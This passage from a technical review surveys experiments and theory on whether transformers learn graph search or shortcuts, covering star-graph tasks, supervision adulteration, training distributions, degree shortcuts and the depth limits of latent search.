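In 2024, Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with a six-layer decoder-only transformer (one with a causal mask throughout). All 44 runs failed on graphs with two to five arms of length 4. Another 44 runs, in which the model had to predict only the first node, also failed.

The first change that worked was to keep each arm's edges together and in order in the edge list and shuffle only the arms. If the query also came before the graph, every run succeeded. However, this version hardly requires search, because the model can find the answer by position. When the edges 12 40, 40 17 and 17 22 always appear in a row, the answer 40 is always the same distance before the target 22.

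Overfitting was another problem. With 100 possible node names, a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different targets, so the model can link the answer to accidental features of the graph and ignore the target. Frydenlund therefore added copies of each training graph with a different target. Decoder-only models still failed when the edges were in random order. An encoder-decoder transformer reads the prompt without a causal mask but writes the answer with one. Trained on next-token prediction with teacher forcing, it succeeded in only 1 of 11 runs with two arms and 3 of 11 with three. A larger model with no causal mask, trained to fill in hidden answer nodes, succeeded in at least 91% of runs for every number of arms.

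### Supervision adulteration

Frydenlund's 2025 paper offers a general explanation. "Supervision" usually means the correct answers that a model learns to predict. Frydenlund also counts the inputs, because the designer of a task chooses them too, and they affect what the model can learn from each answer. In the example with the answer 12 40 17 22, the supervision has three parts:

- The target labels are the nodes that the model has to predict.
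- The target-side inputs are the correct earlier answer nodes, which teacher forcing supplies.
- The source-side inputs are the edge list and the query.

The label 17 could have trained the model to reconstruct the arm, but the inputs contain both 40 and the edge 40 17, so the model learns the Clever Hans shortcut instead. Frydenlund calls this supervision adulteration, meaning that additional input changes what the model learns from a label. The labels 12 and 22 are even easier to predict, since each appears in the query and always has the same position in the answer.

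Frydenlund's account is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, except that Frydenlund thinks the model can keep using the shortcut as long as something else in the training gives it practice on parts of the full problem.

### How hiding a node creates a smaller problem

To predict 40, the model has to start at the target, 22, and step back to 17, then to 40. If training hides 40 in the answer input, the model can't predict 17 by looking up the previous node, so it has to start at 22 and step back once. This is the first half of the computation for 40. On a longer arm, hiding all the nodes after the start produces a series of problems that need one step back, two steps back and so on. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition and considers it necessary for learning the task.

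Masks that hide only some nodes can give the model a different kind of practice. If the answer is 12 40 17 33 22 and only 17 is hidden, the model can find 33 by following two edges forwards from 40. Random masking still works, which Frydenlund takes as a sign that the smaller problems need not match the full one exactly. But random masks also hide the early nodes fairly often, so the model also gets some practice of exactly the right kind.

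Results from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, provide independent support. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that several such models reached near-perfect accuracy on five-arm star graphs. It attributes the useful training signal to cases where the model recovers the path backwards from the target.

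### Results of the modifications

For the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund trained small decoder-only models with eight layers, two attention heads and vectors of length 64. A program generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million per run, so there was no fixed training set to overfit. The query came before the graph, and the number of node names equaled the number of nodes in the graph. Except in experiments on mixing sizes, each model trained on graphs with the same number of arms and the same arm length. Frydenlund ran each setting with five random seeds and counted a run as successful if the model got more than 95% of the paths entirely right.

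None of the 40 runs on the unmodified task succeeded, even when the graph had only nine nodes. A shortage of training graphs therefore cannot explain the failure. In all but one of these runs, the model learned the Clever Hans shortcut and picked the first node at random.

Each cell gives the percentages of successful runs with two, three, four and five arms, in that order. A dash marks a setting that Frydenlund did not report.

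| Change | Next-token loss? | Arm length 4 | Arm length 6 | Arm length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Edges nearer the start come first | yes | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 60, 0, 0 | 40, 0, –, – |
| Random answer nodes hidden | yes | 60, 100, 100, 80 | 60, 80, 40, 0 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stretches of the answer hidden or replaced | yes | 80, 80, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 60, 80, –, – |
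| Query names any node on the arm | yes | 100, 100, 80, 40 | 100, 80, 20, 40 | – |
| Shorter arms mixed in | yes | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 20, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Training mostly on split trees | yes | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 20, 60 | 80, 0, 0, 0 |
| Predict all later nodes, equal weights | no | 100, 100, 20, 20 | 60, 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 20, 0 |
| Predict all later nodes, nearer ones weigh more | no | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 40, 0 | 60, 0, 0, 0 |
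| Rank the later nodes | no | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 80, 60 | 100, 100, 100, 60 |

**Edge order.** Frydenlund's causal-wise shuffling mixes the edges of different arms but puts the edges nearer the start first within each arm. The model then needs only one of the two routing rules that a causal mask otherwise requires. Its high success rates on short arms show that the causal mask accounts for part of the difficulty.

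This result also counts against the claim that decomposition is necessary, although decomposition does seem to help learning a great deal. Causal-wise shuffling hides no nodes and adds no smaller problems, yet the models learned the task. The eight-layer model that Xu and colleagues trained on arms of length 3 also mostly succeeded, without any shorter arms or later answer nodes to learn from. The same kind of model failed at length 4, the shortest length in Frydenlund's baseline, so the two sets of results are compatible.

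Frydenlund either blanked out (masked) answer nodes in the input or replaced them with random nodes from the graph. Replacement should in theory also teach the model that the previous node is unreliable, but neither method was consistently better. Masking worked better when combined with causal-wise shuffling. On graphs with five arms of length 8, the combination succeeded in three of five runs, while masking alone never succeeded. The two changes therefore probably address different difficulties.

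In another experiment, the query could be any node on the correct arm during training but was always the last node in the test. The model only has to copy the query if it is 40, but has to take one step back if it is 17 and two if it is 22. Mixing in shorter arms creates nearly the same set of problems. Both changes worked while leaving the Clever Hans shortcut fully available, which is good evidence that training can succeed without removing it. Mixing graphs with different numbers of arms did not help when the arm length stayed the same, which is expected if the benefit comes from practising on shorter paths.

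The result of the query experiment also depends heavily on details unrelated to planning. In *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), Hu, Ahn and colleagues had tried the same change without success. Frydenlund repeated it under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed training set, 100 node names and the query after the graph. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under the new conditions.

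**Trees and missing edges.** Frydenlund also replaced most of the training graphs with "split trees", in which the route to the target has dead-end side branches. The answer lists each dead end before continuing towards the target. For example, if 40 leads to both 17 → 33 and 51 → 22, the answer is 12 40 17 33 51 22. After 40, the model has to work out which branch contains 22 and write the other one first, which is a small version of choosing an arm. The next difficulty comes after 33, where the shortcut fails because the graph has no edge from 33 to 51.

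Only 10% of the training examples were star graphs, but every run succeeded on star graphs with arms of length 4. Training directly on those graphs had failed every time. Trees with more branches worked less well. They allow several correct orders, and the loss is lower when the model spreads its probability evenly over them. Frydenlund suspects that this reinforces the model's tendency to guess evenly among the start node's neighbours.

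### Losses that look further ahead

The last three changes in the table test the idea of decomposition, but they are not direct evidence on whether next-token prediction is enough, because they add a second loss to the next-token loss. When the input ends at the start node, the model has to identify 40, 17 and 22 all at once. Finding 22 requires only copying, finding 17 requires one step back, and finding 40 requires two.

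The ranking loss works with scores instead of probabilities. At each point in the answer, every node that comes sooner should have a score at least one higher than every node that comes later. For each such pair of nodes a and b, with a before b, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (score(a) − score(b)))

If node 40 scores 2 and node 17 scores 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. The loss also requires every node on the correct arm to score higher than every node off it, which proved crucial in early tests.

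Ranking was the most reliable method on larger graphs, succeeding in every run with two or three arms of length 11 and in three of five runs with two arms of length 14. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a loss that ranks upcoming tokens. On the largest star graph in that study, which had five arms, only this loss led to perfect accuracy, and a model with four multi-token prediction heads failed. Huang and colleagues succeeded with multi-token prediction on graphs with five arms, so the performance of multi-token prediction seems to depend on details of the model and training.

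### Following an arm without having to choose one

Some of the most informative failures came from experiments with scratchpads, intermediate results that the model writes before its answer. In one experiment, Frydenlund had the model list the first node after the shared start and the last node of every arm, sorted by the number of either node. For the arms 12 → 5 → 31 → 8, 12 → 40 → 17 → 22 and 12 → 3 → 26 → 9, the list sorted by first node would be 3 9, 5 8, 40 22. Since the list includes every arm, the model only has to follow each one from end to end, without choosing between them.

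Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all with two arms. The models learned to identify the first nodes and sort them, but could not match each one with the right last node. With four arms, they guessed the first match correctly a quarter of the time, the second a third of the time and the third half the time, as they would by picking at random from the last nodes still available. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part of the star task is reconstructing an arm, not planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan could accept much of this, because they also attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning a chain of steps without supervision on the intermediate ones.

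In another scratchpad, the model could list the nodes of the correct arm in any order. This worked in every run with arms of length 4, but in none with four or five arms of length 8. Frydenlund considers it significant that the models did not discover the easy solution of listing the arm backwards. However, the loss was lowest when they gave equal probability to every node they had not yet listed, so preferring the backward order would have raised it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models can find that order themselves.

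### What the experiments refute

The results show that next-token prediction with teacher forcing can teach a transformer the star task, contrary to the original claim. Changing the query or the arm lengths alters only the training examples, not the loss or the architecture. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes the task as a "textbook adversarial example" for next-token learning and attributes the failure to optimisation under that objective. This is accurate for the unmodified task, which Frydenlund also could not get decoder-only models to learn. But the objective causes the failure only in combination with a particular choice of training examples and edge order.

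Most of the solutions stop working as graphs grow. Longer arms may be harder partly because of the number of layers. Frydenlund estimates that eight layers are enough to follow arms of length 4 or 6 one edge at a time. From length 8 on, the model needs a faster method, such as doubling, and it is unclear whether that is harder to learn. The number of layers would not explain why adding arms also makes the task harder.

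Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. With five arms of length 11, for example, no run with the ranking loss reached 95%, but all five ended well above chance. With only five runs per setting, luck could also have strongly affected the results. When Frydenlund combined varied queries with arm lengths of up to 8, four of five runs succeeded with five arms and none with three.

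Frydenlund expects the problem to matter much less for complex tasks than Bachmann and Nagarajan feared, because the star task is so fragile. This is plausible, since most real training data contains easy and hard versions of similar problems. However, these experiments do not test it. Frydenlund also advises against using star graphs to compare new planning methods, because minor details of the setup can determine whether a model succeeds.

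### Sensitivity to a single token

Decomposition explains how models can learn the first node, but not why it is so hard to learn on its own. In 2024, Frydenlund conjectured that it is hard because the function to be learned is sensitive, meaning that small changes to its input change its output. In the example with three arms, changing only the target from 22 to 8 changes the correct first node from 40 to 5.

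Transformers are known to have difficulty with sensitive functions. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer. *The Belief State Transformer* shows how to turn parity into a star-graph problem in which the model predicts only the first node, so star graphs are at least as hard as parity.

A graph with two arms can be drawn with the start at the top and two nodes, left and right, at each level below it. Between each pair of neighbouring levels, one bit determines whether the edges go straight down or cross over. If the target is at the bottom left, the correct first node is on the left when the number of crossings is even and on the right when it is odd.

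This connection suggests that longer arms should be harder, but it does not explain why training fails even at length 4. An arm of that length has only three places where the edges can cross, and the parity of three bits has eight cases. Dependence on a single token is also not enough to make a task hard. The models in Frydenlund's experiments almost immediately learned to put the target at the end of the answer, which depends entirely on the same token.

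Frydenlund's own tests gave the conjecture little support. If the model struggles because it must rely entirely on the target, showing it other nodes from the correct arm should help. In 2024, Frydenlund compared two ways of training models without a causal mask, one that revealed some of the answer nodes and one that hid them all. The two methods succeeded equally often with two, three and four arms. Revealing nodes helped only with five arms, where it raised the success rate from 64% to 100%.

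In 2025, Frydenlund put several nodes from the correct arm into the query. With arms of length 6, this worked in 3 of 20 runs, while naming a single random node from the arm worked in 12 of 20. A single node does not reduce the sensitivity, so its success fits decomposition better. But the additional nodes may also have made the training examples noisier, and Frydenlund does not rule out the conjecture.

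## The training graphs as the deciding factor

Frydenlund made star graphs learnable mainly by changing the training examples. A broader hypothesis is that the mix of training graphs determines whether a transformer learns to search or learns a shortcut. Saparov and colleagues support this hypothesis with experiments, and Ye and colleagues offer a theory of why some graphs lead transformers to learn the shortcut.

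### Three sources of training graphs

Saparov and colleagues give the model a directed graph without cycles and ask for the next node on a path from a start node to a goal. They define the lookahead of such a problem as

lookahead = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that otherwise share no node with P, and the bars stand for the number of edges. The formula takes a minimum because a search can end in two ways, by reaching the goal or by exhausting every other branch. The lookahead of 2 in the example about Alice would fall to 1 if no edge led on from "has fur", because one step would then be enough to rule out that branch. In a star graph, the lookahead is simply the arm length.

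The training graphs came from three distributions. For the naive distribution, a program arranges the nodes in a row and gives each node one to four parents, most often one, from the nodes before it. It then picks the start and the goal at random. The lookahead of these graphs is usually 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 nodes, values above 6 practically never occur. The star distribution consists of star graphs that vary in the number and length of their arms.

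The balanced distribution is more elaborate. The program first chooses a lookahead, with every value equally likely, and then builds a graph that requires it:

1. It creates a chain of that many edges from the start to the goal.
2. It adds other chains that leave the start and are at least as long.
3. It often adds a chain that leads into the start.
4. It adds further nodes and connects them at random, preferring nodes that already have many edges.

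After the first two steps, the graph is essentially a star. The start is the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. A model could exploit these regularities, which the last two steps remove.

### Training on one kind of graph and testing on another

Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on each distribution, with 883 million examples per model and graphs of up to 41 nodes. The models had no causal mask, so the order of the edges mattered less than in Frydenlund's experiments. They also predicted only one node per problem, so they couldn't use the Clever Hans shortcut, which relies on earlier answer nodes.

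The model trained on naive graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that were rare in its training data. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. One likely reason is that a model can work back from the goal in a star graph without choosing between two parents, whereas naive graphs often require that choice. The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds at lookaheads of up to 20, the largest possible with 41 nodes, since two chains of 20 edges from a shared start use all 41.

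These results clearly show that the training distribution matters, but it is less clear which feature of it matters. Balanced graphs offer fewer shortcuts than naive ones and contain many more problems with a long lookahead. Saparov and colleagues think the naive model failed because of the second difference, but their experiment did not vary the two separately.

Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12, could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond that. Six layers are enough for far longer paths if the reach doubles in each layer, so the limit came from what the model had learned. Saparov and colleagues found that their models merge sets of reachable nodes, but often not the largest available, since the training problems never required it. They also found that fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, whatever the size of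 the model.

The type of graph matters even when the model has to memorise one fixed graph from examples of connected and unconnected pairs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) found that this is easy for low-dimensional grids and hard for graphs made of many separate chains.

### Shortcuts that the data make available

High accuracy on new graphs from the training distribution is weak evidence of search. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a six-layer transformer with a causal mask, trained to decide whether one node is reachable from another in random directed graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges. In half of the examples, the nodes were connected at a distance of one to four edges. The model was right about 80% of the time, recognising every connected pair but only about 60% of the unconnected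 ones.

They then tested the model on graphs made only of cycles, with the two nodes either in the same cycle or in different ones. Every node in a cycle has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so counting edges does not help. The model always answered "connected" and scored 50%, even for nodes only two edges apart.

A simple degree shortcut, a rule based on the number of edges at a node (its degree), explains most of this behaviour. It answers "not connected" if no edge leaves the first node or no edge enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. On the original random graphs, it is right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model. In almost every case where the model answered "not connected", the rule did too.

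Removing one shortcut may leave others in place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a pretrained transformer without a causal mask, on logic problems with rules of up to three premises. They first showed that BERT's architecture can solve all of these problems by constructing weights that do so. They then generated problems by two methods, each able to produce every possible problem. One picks rules and facts at random and works out which statements follow. The other first decides which statements are true and then picks rules that fit.

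Each model was at least 95% accurate on problems generated by the same method as its training data. The model trained on random rules was 57% accurate on six-step problems from the second method, and the model trained on the second method was 53% accurate even on two-step problems from the first. A model trained on both was highly accurate on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55% when the second method was changed slightly.

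Zhang and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts are inherent in logic. For example, adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules more often have positive answers. They argue that no practical procedure can remove all such statistical clues at once.

The success of the balanced distribution is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of this argument. Saparov and colleagues used a simpler task and more than a thousand times as much data, and their model did well on graphs from sources it had not trained on. But BERT trained on both sources also seemed sound until it was tested on a third, so a model that is accurate on three distributions may still fail on a fourth.

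### How one layer can triple the distance

Ye and colleagues derive conditions under which training avoids the degree shortcut. In their task, the model receives the adjacency matrix A of an undirected graph, with 1s on the diagonal, and outputs a score for every pair of nodes. A positive score means the two nodes are connected. The model therefore predicts the whole connectivity matrix at once instead of predicting tokens in sequence, and it has no causal mask.

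Their theory concerns the disentangled transformer. Its initial state is h = [I | A], the identity matrix and the adjacency matrix side by side, so the row for each node lists the node itself and its neighbours. Each layer computes

attention(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

and appends the result to h. Here n is the number of nodes, W is the layer's weight matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If W is the identity matrix, the first layer gives, apart from the factor 1/n,

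(h hᵀ) h = (I + A²) [I | A] = [I + A² | A + A³]

The highest power has risen from A to A³. The next layer repeats the calculation with A³ in place of A, which raises the highest power to A⁹. After L layers the highest power is A^(3^L), and its entry for a pair of nodes is positive exactly when they are at most 3^L edges apart.

A chain from v0 to v9 shows where the factor of three comes from. At first, the row for v0 lists v0 and v1, and the row for v2 lists v1, v2 and v3. The two rows match at v1, so v0 attends to v2 and copies its row, which includes v3. In the second layer, the row for v0 extends to v3, and the row for v6 covers v3 to v9. These rows match at v3, so v0 copies the row for v6, which includes v9. If each row reaches r steps from its vertex, two rows can match when their vertices are up to 2r steps apart, and the copied row adds another r, for a new reach of up to 3r.

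The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues prove that a model with L layers can be right about every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L, a limit they call the model's capacity. They also prove that no model of this kind can do better if all its weights are zero or positive and the graph has enough nodes.

The proof of the limit has two cases. In the first, the model wrongly gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes on some graph. Because the model has no negative weights, later layers cannot cancel the error, and in a two-layer model at most 12 nodes are needed to produce it. If those nodes keep their edges and 11 others form a separate chain of ten edges, the error remains, so the model fails on a graph of diameter 10. In the second case, the model never makes such an error. Information then spreads at most nine edges in two layers,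 so the model misses the connection between the ends of a ten-edge chain.

Trained models had the same limit, even though training allowed negative weights. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine edges apart, and three-layer models for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Beyond those distances, their predictions were unreliable. An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached its limit at nine edges. The exact limit matters for the rest of the theory because a training graph's effect depends on which side of the limit it falls.

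### A local and a global channel

Node numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering a graph should only renumber the answer. Ye and colleagues require each layer to respect this symmetry and work out what the weights must then look like. The matrix W consists of blocks of n × n numbers. Renumbering can move any diagonal entry of a block to any other place on the diagonal, and any off-diagonal entry to any other place off it. Since this must not change the block, all its diagonal entries must be equal, and so must all its off-diagonal entries. Every block therefore has the form

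aI + bJ

where J is a matrix full of 1s. A one-layer model for eight nodes has 256 weights in four blocks, but this condition leaves only eight numbers free. Models that started from random weights came close to this form without any constraint.

The two terms do very different things. When the block that compares neighbours with neighbours has this form, it contributes to the attention scores

A(aI + bJ)Aᵀ = aA² + b ddᵀ

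where d lists the degree of each node, counting its edge to itself. The first part is local. It is positive only for nodes at most two edges apart, and over several layers it builds up the higher powers of A. The second part is global. It gives each pair the product of their degrees, whether or not a path joins them.

This goes wrong, for example, on a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes each, where every node has an edge to all the others in its clique. All degrees are 10, so the global part adds 100b to the score of every pair. The local part adds 10a only to pairs in the same clique. Even if b is only a tenth of a, two unconnected nodes get half the score of two connected ones.

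The global part is more useful on random graphs. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, a node has 1.5 neighbours on average and about a one in five chance of having none. No path reaches an isolated node, while nodes with several edges often belong to the same large component, so the product of two nodes' degrees helps predict whether a path connects them.

### Which graphs strengthen which channel

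To calculate how training changes a and b, Ye and colleagues convert each score z into a probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. With cross-entropy loss, raising the score of a pair changes the loss at a rate of

- α, if the nodes are not connected
- −α(1 − φ)/φ, if they are connected

An unconnected pair always pushes its score down with the same force. The upward force from a connected pair shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The factor (1 − φ)/φ falls from 9 when φ is 0.1 to 1 when φ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when φ is 0.99.

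Increasing the global weights never lowers any score. If D is the rate at which the score of a pair rises with them, the loss changes at a rate of

α · (sum of D over unconnected pairs − sum of D · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs)

When this is positive, gradient descent reduces the global weights. When it is negative, gradient descent increases them.

In a disconnected graph within the model's capacity, the local channel can find every connection. As it does so, φ approaches 1 for the connected pairs, and they stop pushing the global channel up. The unconnected pairs still push it down, so it shrinks. In a connected graph beyond capacity, the global channel grows because there are no unconnected pairs to push it down, and only it can raise the scores of distant pairs, which the local channel scores as zero.

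| Training graph | Effect on the local channel | Effect on the global channel |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected, within capacity | grows until all connections are found | shrinks once most connections are found |
| Connected, within capacity | grows until all connections are found | grows, but the effect fades |
| Connected, beyond capacity | grows, through nearby pairs only | grows |
| Disconnected, beyond capacity | grows, through nearby pairs only | depends on the balance of pairs |

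The theorem rules out the shortcut by showing that the global weights must be zero, but only under certain assumptions. It assumes that the weights are nonnegative and already have the symmetric form. It also assumes that, where training ends, the downward force from unconnected pairs exceeds the upward force from connected ones, on average over all training graphs. The theorem does not derive this balance of forces from the share of graphs within capacity. The separate results for single graphs start from a model whose global weights are all zero, so they show whether training would leave the correct solution, not whether it would reach it. Another proof shows that gradient descent with small steps and a penalty on large weights approaches points where it can no longer make progress, but does not show that it settles on a single one.

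The data used in the experiments also fit the theory imperfectly. About one node in five is isolated, so nearly all the 20-node graphs are disconnected. Connected graphs beyond capacity, the clearest case in which the shortcut should grow, must therefore be very rare. Most graphs beyond capacity are in the last row of the table, where the theory allows either result. The evidence that graphs beyond capacity cause the shortcut comes mainly from the experiment in which Ye and colleagues removed them.

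### Two phases of training

The same formula predicts that the shortcut will grow at first, whatever the training data. Early in training, φ is small even for easy connected pairs, so their upward force is large and both channels grow. Once the model is confident about those pairs, the unconnected pairs have more influence, and the data determine what happens to the global channel.

To observe this, Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on random graphs of eight nodes. At each stage they looked for the matrix of the form aI + bJ, block by block, that was closest to the model's weights. They then calculated how much of the total squared size of the weights each channel accounted for:

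local share = ⟨W, local part⟩ / ‖W‖²

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The global share has the same form, and the two shares add up to 100% if the weights fit the pattern exactly. For a single 8 × 8 block with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the local share is 86% and the global share is 14%. The global share is that large even though b is small because J has 64 nonzero entries and I has only eight.

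Both shares rose during the first phase, which lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps. The local share then kept rising while the global share fell. With unrestricted random graphs, however, the model ended up with a mixture of the two.

Such a mixture explains how a model can do almost perfectly on random graphs and still fail on very regular ones. Degrees alone are not enough to answer correctly for every pair in a random graph, so the model must also have learned some of the local computation.

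### Removing the graphs beyond capacity

If graphs beyond the model's capacity keep it relying on the shortcut, removing them from the training data should help. Ye and colleagues first tried this with the one-layer model, which has a capacity of 3. When they trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, nearly 100% of its weights went to the local channel.

The more important test used the two-layer transformers that had failed on pairs of ten-node chains. Their accuracy was also nearly zero on pairs of ten-node cliques. Lack of depth cannot explain that failure, because connected nodes in these graphs are never more than one edge apart. However, a graph counts as correct only if the model gets all 400 entries of the matrix right, so a score near zero does not mean that most of the predictions were wrong.

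Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of model again on random 20-node graphs, but left out every graph with a diameter above 9. This model generalised to both the chains and the cliques. The rest of the training setup was the same, with a billion graphs that the model saw once each, so this is good evidence that the data caused the original failure. However, the models used ReLU in their attention, where most transformers use softmax.

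The improvement applies only within the model's capacity. A purely local model gives a score of zero to any pair more than nine edges apart, so it should get long graphs from the original distribution wrong, whereas a model using the degree shortcut could at least output a guess for them.

A few training graphs beyond capacity do little harm. When Ye and colleagues varied the share of such graphs, the model remained perfect on pairs of chains as long as the local channel accounted for more than about 90% of the weights. Strictly, the theory would require a global weight of zero, because every node has a degree of at least 1 and any positive b raises the score of every pair, but trained models evidently have some margin for error.

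### Why the graphs must not be too easy

Removing too many hard graphs also causes failure. When Ye and colleagues limited the diameter of the training graphs to 2, the one-layer model handled chains of the size it had trained on but not chains one step longer. With a limit of 4, just above its capacity, it had trouble even with the shorter chains. A limit of 3 gave the best overall results across a range of edge probabilities.

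The algebra may explain the failure with the limit of 2. A one-layer model can find nodes two edges apart by attending to a neighbour and copying its row, which uses A in the attention scores. Only pairs three edges apart require A² in the scores. If the training graphs contain no such pairs, the model can fit them all without learning to use A², which it needs to reach its full range.

This explains why the two groups' advice seems to conflict. Saparov and colleagues improved their models by adding problems with long lookaheads, while Ye and colleagues improved theirs by removing graphs with long paths. The six-layer models of Saparov and colleagues had enough depth for every graph that fitted into the input, and naive graphs were too easy for them. Some training graphs were too hard for the two-layer models of Ye and colleagues. In both cases, the best training data reached or came closer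 to the limit of what the model could represent, but did not exceed it.

A transformer can fail to learn a task even when the graphs are within its capacity. Abbe and colleagues designed a task in which the graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes, and the model has to decide whether two given nodes are in the same cycle. If so, the two nodes are n edges apart. Every node has the same degree, so the model can't use the degree shortcut. For n = 7, six layers should be enough to follow the seven-edge path with a doubling method, yet their six-layer model failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps.

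They explain this by how much of the graph a model must consider to get any useful information. Any set of n − 1 edges looks the same on average whether the graph has one cycle or two, so a model that combines fewer than n edges does no better than guessing. For a related task with one cycle or three, they prove that, under certain assumptions about the model and its initial weights, gradient descent cannot do noticeably better than guessing as the cycles grow.

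Mixing in smaller cycles made the task learnable. When the training data contained every size from n = 2 to n = 7, the model learned the sizes in order and began improving on n = 7 within 30,000 steps. This resembles Frydenlund's success with shorter arms.

Ye and colleagues' task automatically includes such easy cases, because every graph provides a correct answer for each pair of nodes, including nearby ones. A model that has to predict only the first node on a path does not automatically get these cases, even if every graph is within its capacity.

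## The limited depth of search learned from answers alone

Xu and colleagues studied a setting without such easy cases. In each training run, every star graph had the same arm length, and the model output only the first node of the correct arm. They found that models can learn latent search, meaning search within a single forward pass without writing out steps, but only for short arms. A small transformer trained from scratch reached length 3. Most of the larger language models they fine-tuned reached 4 or 5, and the strongest model they tested reached 7 when its prompt contained solved examples.

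### One arm length and one answer

The graphs have 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the target. The edges have no direction, so a search that works back from the target may have to avoid returning to the node it has just left.

The small transformer has eight layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. For each combination of arm length and number of arms, Xu and colleagues trained a new copy on 100,000 graphs, making 500 passes through the data in about 49,000 updates.

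Guessing is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten. To make results comparable, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score, where k is the number of arms:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect performance gives 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten.

A model counts as capable of search at a given length if it beats guessing for at least one number of arms. The probability of doing so well by luck must be at most 1 in 100,000. With two arms and 2,048 test graphs, a model needs an accuracy of about 55%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were tested on only 100 graphs per combination of length and number of arms, so they need 72%.

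### How far each model got

Xu and colleagues started each model at length 3 and moved it to the next length if it succeeded for at least one number of arms. The table shows the numbers of arms for which each trained model succeeded, and a dash means the model had already failed at a shorter length. Qwen is a family of language models with openly available weights.

| Model | Training graphs | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 6 |
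|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | all | none | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | all | all | none | – |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | all | 3, 4, 5, 10 | none | – |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | all | all | 4, 5 | none |
| GPT-4o | 100 | all | all | 2, 3, 5, 10 | none |

Every success in the table has a skill of at least 0.96, and every failure has a skill between −0.11 and 0.08. Graph size does not explain the failures, because GPT-4o solved graphs with 51 nodes (ten arms of length 5) but failed on graphs with 13 nodes (two arms of length 6).

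The smaller Qwen 3 model solved graphs with ten arms of length 4 but not graphs with two, and GPT-4o solved graphs with five arms of length 5 but not graphs with four. There is no obvious reason why fewer arms should make the task harder, so luck in individual training runs probably plays a part. Repeating the runs might move a model's limit by a step.

Making the small transformer bigger did not help. Xu and colleagues tried 16 and 32 layers, up to eight heads per layer, and vectors two and four times as long. No version learned length 4, and some did worse at length 3. The model with eight heads, for example, no longer learned graphs with five arms.

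The larger models had far less training data, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might extend the models' range. They consider this unlikely to solve the problem, partly because performance drops so abruptly from perfect to chance. But the drop would look just as abrupt if longer arms needed more training than the models got. In these experiments, accuracy stays at chance for a while and then jumps suddenly, so a run that stops before the jump looks the same as one that would never have succeeded.

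Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they only prompted it, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Without examples, its average skill was 0.96 at length 3, 0.86 at length 4, 0.46 at length 5 and 0.19 at length 6. Three solved examples in the prompt raised its skill to 0.82 at length 5 and 0.63 at length 6, and the model still beat guessing at length 7, but not at length 8.

The official limit without examples is 5, but this reflects how strict the test is. At length 6, the reported scores amount to about 207 correct answers out of 500, where guessing would give about 138. The scores did not pass the threshold for any single number of arms, but luck is not a plausible explanation for the total. The figure of 7 also differs from the figures in the table because it measures what GPT-5.4 can do after training on a vast range of material, which surely included multi-step problems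 of many lengths, rather than what a model would learn from training on a single length.

### Two stages of training

The small transformer usually learns in two stages. It first learns to name any neighbour of the start node, which brings its accuracy on new graphs to 1/k, where k is the number of arms. If it gives each neighbour equal probability, its loss is log k (0.69 with two arms and 1.61 with five), which is the lowest loss it can reach with a single lookup.

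In the second stage, the model either learns the search or memorises the training graphs. If it learns the search, accuracy on new graphs jumps to nearly 100% and the loss drops sharply. If it memorises the graphs, the loss on them keeps falling while the loss on new graphs rises, and accuracy on new graphs stays at 1/k. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages, and all their failures occurred in the second.

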